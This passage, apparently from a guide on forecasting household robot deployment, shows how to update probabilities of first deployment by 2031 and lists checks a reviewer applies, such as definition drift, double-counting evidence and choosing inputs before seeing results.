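and the chance of first deployment by 2031 rises from 48 to 54 percent. If no such result appears, the chance of rapid progress falls to 36 percent and the forecast for 2031 to 43 percent. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the new forecasts average out at the original 48 percent. If they did not, the forecaster should already have changed the original.

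A good test result might also justify a higher readiness level, which would need a new calculation. If nothing has met the definition by the end of 2028, the forecaster should remove the 21 percent chance of arrival by then. The chance of arrival by the end of 2031 then falls from 48 percent to (48 − 21) / (100 − 21), or about 35 percent, even without other bad news.

### What a reviewer should check

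A change in the definition of the robot is the easiest mistake to miss. A reviewer should check that the forecast doesn't count robots with constant remote help as evidence for a nearly independent robot, and that its success rates are for whole chores in unfamiliar homes.

Another is counting the same progress more than once. Figure's results raised the readiness level and also helped to justify the 60 percent chance of rapid progress. Using them for both is defensible, because the readiness level describes what robots can do now and the 60 percent chance is about how fast they will improve. Shortening the deployment lag as well would need separate evidence about prices, production or demand.

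The reviewer should also check that the calculation includes exactly one allowance for the robots never arriving. The NASA times cover only successes, so leaving out this allowance makes the forecast too optimistic. If someone later replaces the NASA times with records that include failed robots, subtracting another 20 percent would make the forecast too pessimistic.

Finally, the reviewer should ask whether the forecaster chose the judged inputs before seeing the result. Someone who dislikes a result of 48 percent can easily raise it to 57 by assuming that rapid progress is certain, or lower it to 30 by doubting that the robots will ever succeed. Writing down each input and the reason for it before doing the calculation makes this harder. A second person could also choose inputs without seeing the first person's, and the difference between the two results would show how much the forecast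 depends on who made it.
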